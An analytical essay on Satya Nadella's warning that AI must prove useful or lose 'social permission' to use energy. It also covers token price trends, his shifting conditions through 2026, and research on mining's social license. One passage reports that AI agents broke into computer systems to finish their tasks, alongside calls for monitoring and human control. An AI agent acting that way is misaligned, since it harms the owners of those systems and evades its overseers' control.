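# Satya Nadella's warning that AI must be useful or lose social permission

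## What Nadella said at Davos, and why it was news in October

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive since 2014, warned in January 2026 that the public would soon stop letting the AI industry use scarce energy unless AI did some real good in health, education, government and business. He said the industry could lose its "social permission", meaning the public's willingness to let AI companies use electricity and other shared resources. Microsoft has a large stake in keeping that permission. It sells AI assistants for office work, programming and medicine under the brand name Copilot, and it runs data centers, whose computers use electricity to train and run AI models.

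Nadella made the remark on January 20 at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, in a conversation with Larry Fink, who heads the asset manager BlackRock. The full transcript is in Digital Watch's *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft* (2026). Nine months later, Afifi-Sabet (2026) quoted the remark in *Quote of the day by Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella*, a TechRadar column dated October 25. The column belongs to a series on technology figures past and present that often uses older quotations. An August installment whose title begins the same way, TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella*, quoted an email that Nadella sent to staff in February 2014.

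The October headline quotes Nadella as saying "We have to do something useful with AI, or we'll quickly lose social permission", but that sentence is not in the transcript. He first said that the world has to start using AI "to do something useful that changes the outcomes" of people, communities, countries and industries. Then, after a short aside, he said that "we will quickly lose even the social permission" to turn energy, which he called "a scarce resource", into AI output. The headline combines the two statements and leaves out energy, so permission to use electricity for AI becomes permission for AI itself. The difference matters in practice because a town can refuse to host a data center while its residents keep using chatbots.

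TechRadar's *Microsoft CEO urges AI developers* (2026), a report on the Davos session, had already given the fuller wording, quoting the two sentences separately and keeping the word "energy". The summary above Digital Watch's transcript could also mislead anyone looking for the original, because it puts quotation marks around a sentence about having permission "only if we can show that these tokens are improving outcomes". That sentence is a fair paraphrase, but it does not occur in the conversation.

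### The argument, step by step

A token is the small unit of text or other data, often a word or part of a word, that an AI model reads and produces. AI companies charge by the million tokens, and Nadella treats tokens as a commodity that data centers make out of electricity. With that in place, his argument is short:

1. Energy is scarce.
2. Producing tokens uses it.
3. The tokens therefore have to improve health outcomes, education outcomes, the efficiency of the public sector and the competitiveness of private firms, large and small.
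4. If they do not, the public withdraws its permission, and does so quickly.

Nadella's warning contains two claims that need different kinds of evidence. One is that AI has to improve outcomes in the areas he listed. Researchers can check whether it does by comparing people who have an AI tool with people who don't. The best method is a randomized trial, in which chance decides who gets the tool, so researchers can reasonably attribute later differences between the groups to the tool rather than to the kind of person who signs up for it.

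The other claim is that people will consent to AI if it is useful. A randomized trial of a tool can't settle this, because it depends on what voters, neighbors and local officials do. Nadella said only that AI would lose permission if it weren't useful, which leaves open whether useful AI would keep it. But his remedy was to spread AI faster and get results from it, and that would preserve permission only if usefulness is enough, or nearly enough. It may not be, since someone can think that AI helps hospitals enormously and still object to a data center's effect on local power bills.

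### Supply, demand and the bubble test

Nadella made the permission remark in answer to a question about diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use across firms, sectors and countries. He had just told Fink that if each firm and each country used tokens to raise productivity, there would be "surplus everywhere". By surplus he meant the gain left over once the costs of using AI are paid. Fink replied that surplus could be scary too and asked whether it meant fewer workers, then asked how AI would spread. Nadella responded to the question about spread without ever directly answering the one about workers.

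His plan for diffusion has a supply side and a demand side. On the supply side, he wants every country to keep improving its "tokens per dollar per watt", his measure of how much AI output a place gets for its money and power. Cheap energy, cheap construction and better chips all raise it, and he expects GDP growth anywhere to track it. He also wants data centers, which he calls "token factories", in every part of the world and connected to the public grid, since he doubts private on-site power can scale in the long run.

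The measure is loose. Read literally, it divides tokens by both dollars and watts, so if a data center doubled in size at constant efficiency, its score would halve, because tokens would double while dollars times watts would quadruple. It makes more sense as shorthand for two ratios, tokens per dollar and tokens per watt. More seriously, neither ratio depends on what people do with the tokens, so a country could lead the world on both and still fail the test of outcomes that Nadella had just set.

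That leaves a lot for the demand side to do. "Every firm has to start by using it," he said, and managers have to redesign how work flows through the company instead of adding AI to old routines. Workers have to learn the tools, which he thinks matters more for diffusion than anything else. He recalled that in the global South, learning Excel or Word used to lead to a job. He said smartphones had not done the same, despite their wide reach, but AI skills should. He gave two examples of success: a doctor who gets more time with patients because AI handles the notes, and a farmer in rural India who, around the start of 2023, used an early chatbot in a local language to understand farm subsidies and have a form filled in.

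Fink also asked about a bubble, meaning investment that runs far ahead of any return. Nadella said a "telltale sign" of one would be "if all we're talking about are the tech firms", because the whole boom would then consist of technology companies spending on supply. A healthy sign would be something like a successful drug that reached the market because AI sped up its clinical trial. He said this sort of thing was already happening, but didn't name a drug.

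Press reports that week suggested that AI had not yet passed Nadella's test. Angelo (2026), in *Satya Nadella’s biggest AI bubble warning yet*, cited his remarks alongside a survey of chief executives by the accounting firm PwC, in which only 10% to 12% of companies reported gains in revenue or costs from AI and 56% reported getting nothing out of it. A Financial Times report, published in The Irish Times as *AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns* (2026), cited data from technology companies, including Microsoft, showing that the productivity benefits were concentrated in rich countries. Neither finding shows that AI is a bubble. Surveys of executives are a crude measure, and Nadella's claim was about where the benefits end up, not where they stood in January 2026.

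The bubble test and the permission test both require benefits outside the technology industry, but AI could pass the first and still fail the second. If AI made banks and insurers much more profitable, investors could stop worrying about a bubble, while people living near the data centers might have noticed no benefit.

### Do token prices halve every three months?

Nadella is confident that surplus will appear partly because token prices are falling. "Token pricing basically drops by a half every three months," he told Fink, and so firms can plan for further declines. At that rate, four halvings a year would cut the price to one sixteenth. A batch of tokens that costs $16 today would cost $1 in a year and about six cents a year after that.

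Whether this is right depends on which price he meant, which he didn't specify. He may have meant the price of a fixed level of ability, which can be measured by tracking the cheapest way to match an older model's score on a standard test. The research group Epoch AI did this in 2025 for six tests. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) priced the whole test run instead of the single token, because newer "reasoning" models produce many more tokens to reach an answer.

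The other candidate is the price of the tokens on sale, regardless of quality. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) fitted curves to 62 list prices from 2020 to 2026, sorted into economy, mid-tier and flagship models. In *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, Roytburg (2026) reported what businesses effectively paid, using data from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2025), the abstract of a talk by the Amazon economist Andrey Fradkin, gives a trend in usage-weighted prices on the model marketplace OpenRouter and on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

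Converting all of these into the time a price takes to halve makes them comparable with Nadella's figure:

| Source | What it prices | Change | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadella at Davos | "Token pricing" | 16-fold fall per year | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | A fixed test score | 9- to 900-fold fall per year | 1.2 to 3.8 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A full test run at a fixed score | 5- to 10-fold fall per year | 3.6 to 5.2 months |
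| Roytburg | What firms paid per token | 41% fall, March to September 2026 | About 8 months |
| Du | List price, economy models | 47% fall per year | 13 months |
| Du | List price, mid-tier models | 36% fall per year | 19 months |
| Stanford Digital Economy Lab | Average price, weighted by use | Roughly flat | None |

Nadella's figure, a halving every three months, is reasonable for the price of a given ability but much too fast for the price of a token. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a journal article by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, also supports him on the price of ability, reporting that the "price of intelligence" fell roughly a thousandfold. But the token price that Roytburg reported fell 41% between March and September 2026, while halving every three months would have cut it by about 75%. Du's estimates are the least reliable of the set, because the fitted curves explain less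 than a third of the variation in prices. There is no clear downward trend for flagship models.

The two readings differ because many buyers move up to a better model when one comes out, and better models tend to cost more to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, while any fixed level of performance rapidly became cheaper over the same period.

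This also makes "commodity" a somewhat imprecise word. Wheat of a given grade sells at about the same price whoever grew it, but a million output tokens cost anywhere from $0.47 to $25 among the ten models that *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) lists with their September 2026 prices. In October, *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reported that token price indexes had fallen sharply and that no single price captures the whole market. By late November, according to *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026), token prices and the rental prices of the chips that produce them had moved in opposite directions over the year.

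So last year's capability will probably be cheap for firms soon, while the bill for always using the best model may well go up. Nadella later made a related point in a December 6 essay, urging companies to ask how much intelligence a task is worth, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs*.

Cheaper tokens don't necessarily reduce energy use either, and the social permission Nadella described was permission to use energy. If each token needed a sixteenth of the electricity but people generated twenty times as many, total consumption would still rise by a quarter.

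### First reactions

Some of the journalists who first covered the warning took it at face value. In TechRadar's January report, Eric Hal Schwartz read it as a sign that the industry was close to the limit of what the public would tolerate from systems that use a lot of energy and have unclear benefits.

Others heard a sales pitch. In PC Gamer's *Microsoft CEO warns that we must 'do something useful' with AI* (2026), Tyler Wilde noted that Nadella leaves it to employers and job seekers to "more or less, just start using AI" once the infrastructure exists. Wilde granted that automatic transcription is handy and that some doctors like it, but worried that so many uses of AI amount to transcribing audio, summarizing text and fetching bits of code. The article also mentioned a British police chief who had just resigned over an error by Microsoft's Copilot, and a report by researchers associated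 with the MIT Media Lab that 95% of organizations were getting no return from AI. Wilde also complained that the data center build-out had made computer memory too expensive for ordinary buyers.

In *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella wants our “social permission” continue our mindless march*, Wright more bluntly interpreted Nadella's remarks as a lament that people weren't adopting AI fast enough, and so weren't giving Microsoft the permission it needed to keep forcing AI on them.

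A further objection is that the industry can't lose permission the public was never asked to give. Schwartz's version was that people had broadly accepted technology companies' use of resources in return for convenience, which is toleration and much weaker than consent. Nadella's argument still holds if he means only toleration, because people can stop tolerating something they never agreed to. It works as a prediction, but it is a weak justification for using the energy. Nothing in his plan gives the public a say, since the tasks he set at Davos were for companies, workers and governments.

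Nadella profits from AI adoption, which is a good reason to check what he says, but that doesn't make his warning false. It was also somewhat awkward for him to say in front of investors. The poor returns that Wilde and Angelo cited don't count against the warning either, and if anything they are what he was warning about.

Nadella's motive does matter in judging his remedy. He told Fink that firms which see no immediate gain in productivity still "have to do the hard work" of changing how they operate. That could well be true, and earlier technologies give it some support. But it means that Microsoft can always blame a disappointing result on too little adoption, and the remedy for that is to use more of what Microsoft sells. To avoid this circular reasoning, Nadella would have to say in advance how much improvement would count, by what date, and who would measure it. At Davos, he named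 four areas but gave no target for any of them.

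## How Nadella's condition changed from 2025 to December 2026

Nadella had been talking about social permission for seven months before Davos, and he kept setting conditions for AI throughout 2026. His conditions changed several times, both in what AI had to do and in who had to make it happen.

| Date | Venue | What AI has to do | Who has to make it happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 17, 2025 | Y Combinator talk | Justify the electricity it uses | The AI industry |
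| Reported December 1, 2025 | Interview with Mathias Döpfner | Do good in return for energy | The AI industry |
| December 29, 2025 | Blog post, "Looking Ahead to 2026" | Have a measurable effect in the real world | Whoever builds and deploys AI systems |
| January 20, 2026 | Davos | Improve health, education, government and business | Companies, workers and governments |
| June 14, 2026 | Blog essay | Leave other industries with value of their own | Makers of the leading models, and their customers |
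| June 2026 | Wall Street Journal interview | Give people agency and economic opportunity | AI companies |
| July 26, 2026 | CNN interview | Raise GDP across the whole economy | Not specified |
| September 13, 2026 | Post on X | Help humanity and stay under human control | AI developers, with outside evaluators |
| November 2026 | Roundtable with reporters | Leave room for labor and for more than one firm | Not specified |
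| December 6, 2026 | Blog essay | Produce a verified outcome that is worth its cost | Each firm that uses AI |

The penalty Nadella described for failure also changed. In 2025, it was that the industry could lose its electricity. In September 2026, it was that pursuing very powerful AI would not be worthwhile, and by December it was that a firm that got things wrong would have wasted its money. The later statements are weaker evidence of what Nadella thinks the public will tolerate, because some of them are about what is wise or profitable.

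### Electricity

Nadella gave the June 2025 talk at AI Startup School, an event in San Francisco run by the startup investor Y Combinator. The description of the recording, Y Combinator's *Satya Nadella* (2025), lists among his topics "the social permission required to use that compute", where compute means the processing power that AI runs on. Nadella put computing at 2% to 3% of US electricity use and thought the share might double. He made much the same point to Mathias Döpfner, who runs the German media group Axel Springer, saying that the industry had to earn permission for its energy use by doing good. That condition is easy to meet, since almost any technology does some good to someone.

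The post of December 29, 2025 was stricter. Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO* quotes the condition: "For AI to have societal permission it must have real world eval impact." An "eval" is industry jargon for a test that scores an AI model, usually on a fixed set of problems. Nadella seems to have meant that AI should be judged by what it changes outside the laboratory. He also wanted society to build a consensus on where scarce energy, computing power and talent should go, according to Particle.news' *Nadella Debuts Blog to Reframe AI, Faces 'Microslop' Backlash*. This is one of the few versions of his condition that give people outside the industry a part in that decision. He left that part out when he spoke at Davos three weeks later.

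Most of the coverage focused instead on Nadella's request that readers get beyond arguments about "slop", the slang term for low-quality AI output. GamesRadar's *Microsoft CEO resorts to blogging in defense of AI* replied that this is what someone tired of losing those arguments would say. Users were annoyed that Microsoft kept putting Copilot into Windows and Office. None of these complaints were about electricity, which suggests that a company can also lose goodwill through the product itself, with people who will never live near a data center.

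### Jobs, and "a few models that eat everything they see"

On June 14, 2026, Nadella published an essay on the future of the company in an economy full of AI. Climateer Investing (2026), a blog, reproduced the key passage, in which he wrote that there is "no societal permission for an AI future that hollows out entire ...". He now warned that people might refuse an economic arrangement in which a few AI models capture the value that everyone else creates. He said the refusal would come from "the political economy", which presumably means voters, governments and businesses together.

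The danger he has in mind works roughly like this. A company that uses an outside model for its daily work exposes what it knows, such as how it prices a contract or which customer complaints are serious. If the model's owner can learn from that, it can sell the same know-how to the company's competitors, or enter the business itself. The company's advantage then becomes a commodity. (This depends on the owner being able to learn from its customers' use, which a contract can forbid.)

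His remedy is for each organization to build its own "learning loop" from its private data and its own tests, as The Next Web's *Microsoft's Nadella turns on the AI giants he helped build* explains. In a September interview on the *All-In* podcast, he said a company can check whether it has done this by swapping out the underlying model, according to the Chinese account *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型* (林, 2026). If the company's scores on its own tests collapse, it depends too heavily on that model.

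Nadella supports the essay's political claim mainly with an analogy. In the first phase of globalization, he wrote, outsourcing hollowed out whole industrial economies while "the GDP numbers looked fine on the surface", and people still feel the consequences. This is a pretty good argument that concentrated gains can do lasting damage, but it seems to be evidence against his claim that "the political economy will simply not tolerate it". Governments tolerated outsourcing for decades, and the eventual backlash didn't bring most of the factories back. If AI follows that pattern, the industry will lose permission slowly and too late to help the people who lost out, not quickly, as he had said at Davos.

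About a week after the essay, in an interview for The Wall Street Journal's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella*, Nadella objected to a combination of messages from the leading AI companies: that white-collar jobs are finished, that the technology could be a weapon, and that the same companies need all the power for data centers. He named no one, but the article points out that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had predicted that AI could wipe out half of entry-level jobs by 2029. Nadella also criticized executives who see AI as a way to cut costs by eliminating jobs. "How about we think about reorganizing the jobs?" he said.

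Bellamy (2026), in *Microsoft CEO wants people to shut up about AI*, took all this as a request for silence. That's a bit unfair, because Nadella said in the same interview that "no amount of just narrative is going to do it" and that the industry had to do "the hard work in earning the social permission". In his view, people needed to feel they had agency and economic opportunity. But Bellamy also wrote that business leaders were already using AI as an excuse to eliminate jobs. This criticism is harder to answer, since Nadella himself conceded that there would be "a lot of displacement".

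Nadella's wish for less talk of job losses could also undermine the permission he wants. If Amodei's forecast is right, people who accepted AI because nobody mentioned layoffs didn't know what they were accepting, and they will probably withdraw their acceptance when the layoffs arrive. If the forecast is wrong, the talk needlessly harms AI's reputation and Nadella has a point. His advice therefore depends on a prediction about the labor market, which he didn't offer beyond saying that "there is a path".

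In July, Fareed Zakaria asked Nadella on CNN whether AI was a bubble. Nadella answered that productivity had to turn into "very broad-based economic growth", raising GDP across the whole economy, or "we're not going to have this movie end well" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*). Six weeks earlier, he had complained that under globalization GDP looked fine while industries emptied out. He may have said "broad-based" to address this, but GDP is a total and can't show whether growth was broad. That would take something like wages or employment by region and occupation, and he mentioned neither.

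### Human control

Until September 2026, Nadella's conditions were mostly about what AI produces and who gets it. Then Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", arguing that AI's capabilities were growing too fast for work on its risks to keep up. Nadella responded on X on September 13, writing about superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. If AI "is not helping humanity and under human control, it's not worth pursuing", he wrote. Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity* covers the post at length. An AI system that cured diseases but was not under human control would fail this condition, so it is the first of his conditions that usefulness alone can't meet.

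He welcomed "deliberate pacing" and "embedded evaluators", who are outside testers working inside AI companies. He said decisions about the most advanced AI could not rest with "a handful of entities", and he wanted countries and academics to have a voice. But in the same post he asked the industry to "accelerate and spread the benefits of AI", as quoted in IANS's *AI not worth pursuing unless it helps humanity* (2026).

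"Control" also has two meanings in the post that are easy to confuse. It can mean that people can stop or correct an AI system, or that a business customer owns its data and can adjust its own models. Compton (2026), in *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*, lists the two together as things Nadella called for. They are quite different, because a bank could own every part of its AI system and the system could still do something nobody at the bank wanted.

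On *All-In* two days later, Nadella described safety as an engineering problem. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into computer systems to finish their work. According to 林, Nadella compared this to a database bug that destroys customers' data. He said a developer has to stop and fix such a bug, and AI companies should do the same, with continuous monitoring of agents and independent testing.

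This is a sensible rule for when to stop, but it gives less guidance on how to fix the problem. A database engineer can usually find the faulty code, whereas Nadella granted in the same interview that AI is still an experimental science whose workings people don't fully understand. He went further in October, when, as Constantin reports, he told the podcast 20VC that he had been wrong to expect larger models to bring alignment, meaning AI that reliably does what its makers intend. In December he praised a White House accord on superintelligence that six companies, not including Microsoft, had signed in September.

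Nadella criticized his own industry later that month. "I think we are way too self-obsessed," he said, adding that ordinary people want to see AI's benefits. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft's CEO admits the AI industry is self-obsessed*, agreed and applied the criticism to Microsoft, where leaders of the AI division kept talking about science-fiction futures while PC users wondered why their operating system needed a chatbot.

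In June, Nadella had faulted other AI leaders for frightening the public, but in November he described some fairly distant futures that were no more reassuring. His warning was about monopoly rather than unemployment or weapons. At a roundtable after the keynote of Microsoft's Ignite conference, he told reporters that a single dominant model could become a healthcare company or a bank, or could "take over the government". If there is only one firm, he said, "then it's over". Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026) reproduces much of The Verge's report of the session.

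The roundtable is still useful because Nadella described how the public might withdraw permission. He said that in a democracy nobody could win an election "if there's only capital and there's no labor". He presumably meant that politicians who defended such an economy would lose to politicians who promised to end it. People can look for signs of this in election results and new laws.

### Cost: how much intelligence a task is worth

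Nadella wrote in *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence* (December 6, 2026) that advancing AI's abilities without finding good uses for them is like building a "railroad to nowhere". He linked the phrase to an interview he had given Jim Cramer on CNBC on November 18. The essay's first frontier is building more capable AI, and he accepts that the industry needs to debate the pace of that work. The second is using AI to get results at a reasonable cost, and he thinks that race is only beginning.

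For the second frontier, he borrows from the economist George Stigler, who asked in 1961 how long a buyer should keep looking for a lower price. Each new quote might be lower than the best one so far, but the likely saving shrinks as the search goes on, while the effort of getting another quote stays the same. The buyer should stop when the expected saving is no longer worth that effort.

To put numbers on this, suppose shops charge anything from $400 to $600 for the same washing machine, every price in that range is equally likely, and each quote takes up $5 worth of the buyer's time. After n quotes, the lowest price will on average be

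400 + 200/(n + 1) dollars.

Four quotes get the buyer down to $440, five to about $433 and six to about $429. The buyer should stop at five, because the fifth quote saves $6.67 but the sixth saves only $4.76, which is less than it costs. If prices ran from $300 to $700 instead, it would pay to get eight quotes. Someone buying ten machines at the original prices should get 19. Searching pays most when prices vary a lot and when more money is at stake.

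Nadella wants firms to treat intelligence the same way, by asking "how much intelligence the task is worth" and paying for no more than that. For example, a small model might process 95% of forms correctly at 2 cents each, while a large one manages 97% at 60 cents. If a mistake costs $20 to fix, the large model prevents 40 cents' worth of mistakes per form for an extra 58 cents, so the firm should use the small one. If a mistake costs $2,000, the large model prevents $40 worth per form and is well worth the extra 58 cents.

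He suggests sending hard cases to the best models and routine ones to cheaper models. "Decision engines", small programs that choose from a fixed set of options in milliseconds, would route each case. He says that models are already capable enough for much everyday office work, and that a firm using a more powerful model than it needs may take on extra risk if that model is not well aligned.

The analogy with Stigler is good but not perfect, because a shopper can read a price tag, while a firm often can't tell how good an AI model's answers are, let alone how much better another model's would be. Nadella's solution is for the firm to start with the most capable model available, define a good outcome, turn that definition into a test, and see whether something cheaper can pass it.

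His example is a system that Unilever, the consumer goods company, built with Microsoft's help to process trade claims. These are typically retailers' requests for money they say a manufacturer owes them, for instance for running a promotion. The team began with a frontier model, wrote a benchmark, and collected claims and records of how the model had handled them. It used these to tune open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The tuned models did about as well as the frontier model on the benchmark "at a fraction of the cost", and Unilever kept control of the intellectual property. Nadella observes that trade claims don't get harder when someone releases a better model.

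I would find this more convincing with numbers.

Nadella's essay doesn't give the size of the saving or the error rate, and he is describing a system his own company helped build. The example makes it plausible that firms can do routine work with cheaper models, but it doesn't show whether anyone outside Unilever is better off.

That gap matters for social permission because Stigler's rule compares a buyer's own costs and gains, and Nadella's compares a firm's. Neither includes a neighbor's higher electricity bill or a clerk's lost job unless the firm has to pay for it. The essay does give firms a procedure for the "real world eval impact" he had asked for a year earlier, but the firm now writes, takes and grades the test, and the public might have picked a different one.

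### Does the condition change to suit Microsoft?

Critics have noticed that Microsoft tends to sell what Nadella says AI needs. Hunt's *Microsoft's CEO thinks AI's future depends on a single outcome* (2026) describes the December essay's argument as strong but also convenient for the company behind Copilot. RCPmag's *Nadella Argues AI's Next Battleground Is the Ecosystem* (2026) called the June essay "a sovereignty argument, and a vendor strategy", since Microsoft wants to be the place where companies store and use the knowledge they are protecting. Ojha's *Satya's Convenient Truth* describes the line about societal permission as "both reassurance and strategy", because spreading AI across many firms limits the power of the labs and also makes Microsoft the layer through which those firms reach AI.

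The timing fits the charge. When Nadella attacked the dominance of a few models, Microsoft had no competitive frontier model of its own, The Wall Street Journal reported, and Copilot subscribers increasingly preferred rivals such as Google's Gemini. Microsoft had just released a set of low-cost models and an agent that lets customers choose among several. Nadella spoke openly about the commercial benefit in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, also from June, saying that an ecosystem of many AI builders gave Microsoft "a unique competitive angle".

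His own test for dependence can also be applied to Microsoft. A company that can easily swap one model for another may still be unable to leave the Microsoft platform that holds its data, tests and records, in which case it has exchanged dependence on a model for dependence on Microsoft. Stanciuc reports that Microsoft executives said in July that Copilot was getting scarce computing capacity ahead of Azure customers. That is hard to reconcile with a promise of broad access for everyone else.

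In June 2026 Nadella was telling other executives to reorganize jobs instead of eliminating them. Microsoft's own layoffs give workers reason to ask why it didn't do that itself, although the layoffs alone don't show that AI replaced the people who left.

Nadella's arguments, like his Davos warning, serve his own interests, but they can still be right, provided they have support beyond his word. Some of them do. Customers are better off if they can change suppliers, and Stigler's rule is sound whether or not Microsoft sells the cheap models. The prediction that societies will refuse an AI economy with a few big winners has much less support, so his interest in it should make readers more cautious.

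The charge also goes too far if it means that every version helps Microsoft. The company has invested billions in OpenAI, which was one of the targets of the June essay's rebuke, according to Battelle Media's *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?* (2026). Telling customers to buy less intelligence per task could reduce what they spend on Microsoft's cloud, unless they find many more tasks. Nadella also gave opponents of Microsoft's data centers a standard to hold the company to when he said that the industry must earn its electricity. The changes follow the public debate quite closely, too. The September post answered Amodei, for instance, and the June interview came after a year of warnings about jobs. Commercial interest probably explains the remedy he recommends better than the problem he chooses to address.

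### Conditions that conflict

Some of the conditions conflict with each other, so the changes matter more than they would if each new condition were just one more for AI to meet.

The clearest conflict is between productivity and jobs. At Davos, AI had to make government more efficient and firms more competitive, and in June it had to avoid hollowing out industries. Suppose AI lets each worker at a company produce 20% more, but the company sells only 5% more. It then needs 12.5% fewer hours of work. This meets the Davos condition, but if enough companies in the same industry do the same, AI fails the June condition. Sales would have to grow by 20% to keep everyone's hours the same. Nadella was hoping for growth on that scale when he spoke on CNN, but no single firm can bring it about, and the December rule gives firms no reason to keep staff they don't need.

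Openness and human control are also hard to combine. Nadella wants open-weight models to thrive, partly because they stop a few companies from controlling AI. But a developer can't recall weights it has released, so his advice to stop and fix a dangerous bug doesn't work for copies people have already downloaded. This matters little for a model that processes trade claims, but a lot for one that can find security flaws or help design a pathogen. Nadella doesn't say in his statements which models he would consider too dangerous to release this way.

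Nadella's statements about speed are easier to reconcile. In a September post he wanted both deliberate pacing and faster diffusion. The December essay separates the two, so that developers can take more time over the next generation of models while everyone else learns to use the current one. This would also suit his original condition about energy, because sending routine work to small models should use less electricity per task. But the current models would have to be safe enough to spread quickly, and the agents that broke into other systems in 2026 are a reason to doubt that, at least for the most capable models.

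## What mining companies learned about social license

Most of Nadella's conditions assume that people will consent to an industry that does them enough good. Mining companies have had about thirty years to find out whether this is true. Their products are useful, since cars, power lines and data centers all need metal, but communities have still delayed and stopped mines. The industry says those mines lacked a "social license to operate", meaning a community's continuing acceptance of a company's activity, as distinct from its legal permits. Researchers have since tried to measure where that acceptance comes from. Benefits matter, but near a mine they seem to matter less than how the company treats people.

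### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "social license to operate" was in use before March 1997, when Jim Cooney, an executive at the Canadian mining company Placer Dome, is usually said to have coined it at a World Bank conference. Cooney gives that account himself in *Reflections on the 20th anniversary of the term 'social licence'*. Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression 'social licence to operate'*, found the exact words in an education thesis from May 1996, a speech by a Shell director that June, and a newspaper report that August about the head of National Australia Bank, all of which used the phrase as if people already knew it.

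Companies had talked about a plain "licence to operate" for longer. Mark Goyder, who ran a British inquiry into the future of business from 1993 to 1995, told Vanclay he recalled hearing of the idea in 1992 from a former managing director of BP, who said it was common in the extractive industries. The idea may therefore have come from oil and mining after all. In 1993 Goyder warned that a community unhappy with business "may decide to regulate". Nadella's warning is much the same, but it also concerns electricity.

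The banker Don Argus gave one of the earliest definitions. He said a bank's license consisted of the trust it had built, its reputation, and people's belief that it was adding real value to communities. So usefulness was one part of the idea from early on, along with trust and reputation.

### How it differs from a permit

People can withdraw a social license whenever they change their minds. It has no document or issuing office, unlike a legal permit, which a government agency issues in writing and a company can usually rely on until it expires. According to Oxfam America's *Critical Mineral Security and the Social License to Operate* (2025), a mining company without a social license may face conflict and lawsuits that cause costly delays or shut the project down.

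A company therefore tends to seek the license from whoever can cause trouble, and they aren't always the people with the most to lose. In December 1996, Jerry Ellis, deputy chairman of the mining company BHP, admitted making this mistake along the Ok Tedi river system in Papua New Guinea. He said the company had dealt with most of the communities on the river, but the group with the worst sedimentation "hadn't been sufficiently clearly in our sights". BHP had talked to them without listening carefully enough. It took a long court fight, which ended in a settlement, to get the company's full attention.

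### The ladder from rejection to identification

Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier, two consultants who worked with mining companies, set out the best-known model of social license in 2011. It has four levels:

- **Withheld or withdrawn:** the community rejects the project and may try to stop it.
- **Acceptance:** people put up with it.
- **Approval:** people think it is a good thing and support it.
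- **Psychological identification:** people see the project as partly their own.

A company moves from rejection to acceptance by gaining legitimacy. It moves from acceptance to approval by gaining credibility, which comes from agreeing on each side's responsibilities and then keeping to them. The highest level requires trust, which is built through working together and sharing risks, and few projects reach it.

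*How do natural resource dependent firms gain and lose a social licence?* (Dumbrell, Adamson and colleagues, 2021) explains that the lowest requirement in this model is economic legitimacy, meaning that a company can't get a license at all unless the people it affects are better off economically. Nadella's warning fits this well, but the model gives no reason to think that more usefulness would take the industry past acceptance, which is only one step above rejection.

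### What surveys near mines found

Thomson and Boutilier's ladder describes a community's attitude. Kieren Moffat and Airong Zhang, researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, wanted to know what produces it. Moffat and Zhang (2014), in *The paths to social licence to operate*, surveyed residents of an Australian mining region over time. They asked about

- the mine's effects on social infrastructure, such as housing and medical care
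- how much contact people had with the company, and how good it was
- procedural fairness, or whether people felt they had a say in decisions
- trust in the company
- acceptance of the mine

They analyzed the answers with path analysis, a statistical method that estimates several links in a chain at once. As an example with made-up numbers, suppose people who rate the company one point fairer also trust it half a point more, and each extra point of trust goes with 0.6 points more acceptance. Fairness then adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 points of acceptance through trust. The method can also estimate a direct effect, which is what fairness adds among people who trust the company equally.

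People accepted the mine more when they trusted the company, and they trusted it more when they had better contact with it, thought its procedures were fair and saw less harm to local services. Harm to services reduced acceptance mainly by damaging trust.

This doesn't prove that fair treatment causes acceptance. A woman whose son works at the mine may like the company for that reason and then describe it as fair. Repeated surveys help establish which came first, but they can't rule out this explanation.

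The study is also a poor test of whether benefits earn consent, because it put good and bad impacts on a single scale. In the master's thesis *On granting a social license to operate*, Kleene (2020) points out that someone can welcome better infrastructure and resent higher house prices at the same time. Kleene measured positive and negative impacts separately, using a 2017 survey of 403 people who lived near a mine in southern Portugal. The results supported the same overall model, with trust again linking impacts to consent. But positive impacts had more influence than negative ones, which gives Nadella's claim some support.

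The survey offers only limited support, though. The mine was already popular, with an average approval of 8.2 out of 10, so the survey shows little about how a disliked company could win people over. Also, about half of the respondents said the company had never contacted them, yet the average rating for the quality of contact was about 8 out of 10. Unless only the people with some contact answered that question, many were rating contact they had never had. They may have been expressing general goodwill, and the same could be true of their answers about benefits.

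### Benefits count for more at a distance

For *Understanding the social licence to operate of mining at the national scale*, Zhang, Moffat and colleagues surveyed 5,121 people in Australia, 5,122 in China and 1,598 in Chile. Acceptance of mining depended on procedural fairness, confidence in how government and others oversee the industry, and whether people thought the benefits were fairly shared. Each factor affected acceptance both directly and through trust, though how much varied by country. In China, sharing the benefits seemed especially important, according to CSIRO's *Chinese attitudes towards mining*, and people in mining regions were the most accepting.

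Those factors don't include the total size of the benefit. A mine could double its profits and become less acceptable if people thought the wrong side was keeping the money.

Moffat, McCrea and colleagues (2024), in *Australian attitudes toward mining*, surveyed 6,448 people and found that 72% believed mining would support the country's future prosperity. Only 52% thought mining communities got a fair share of the benefits, and 61% said mining harmed the environment. Average trust in the industry was 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. Nearly everyone who worries about AI's image would be glad if 72% of the public expected AI to support prosperity, but in mining that belief evidently hasn't produced much trust.

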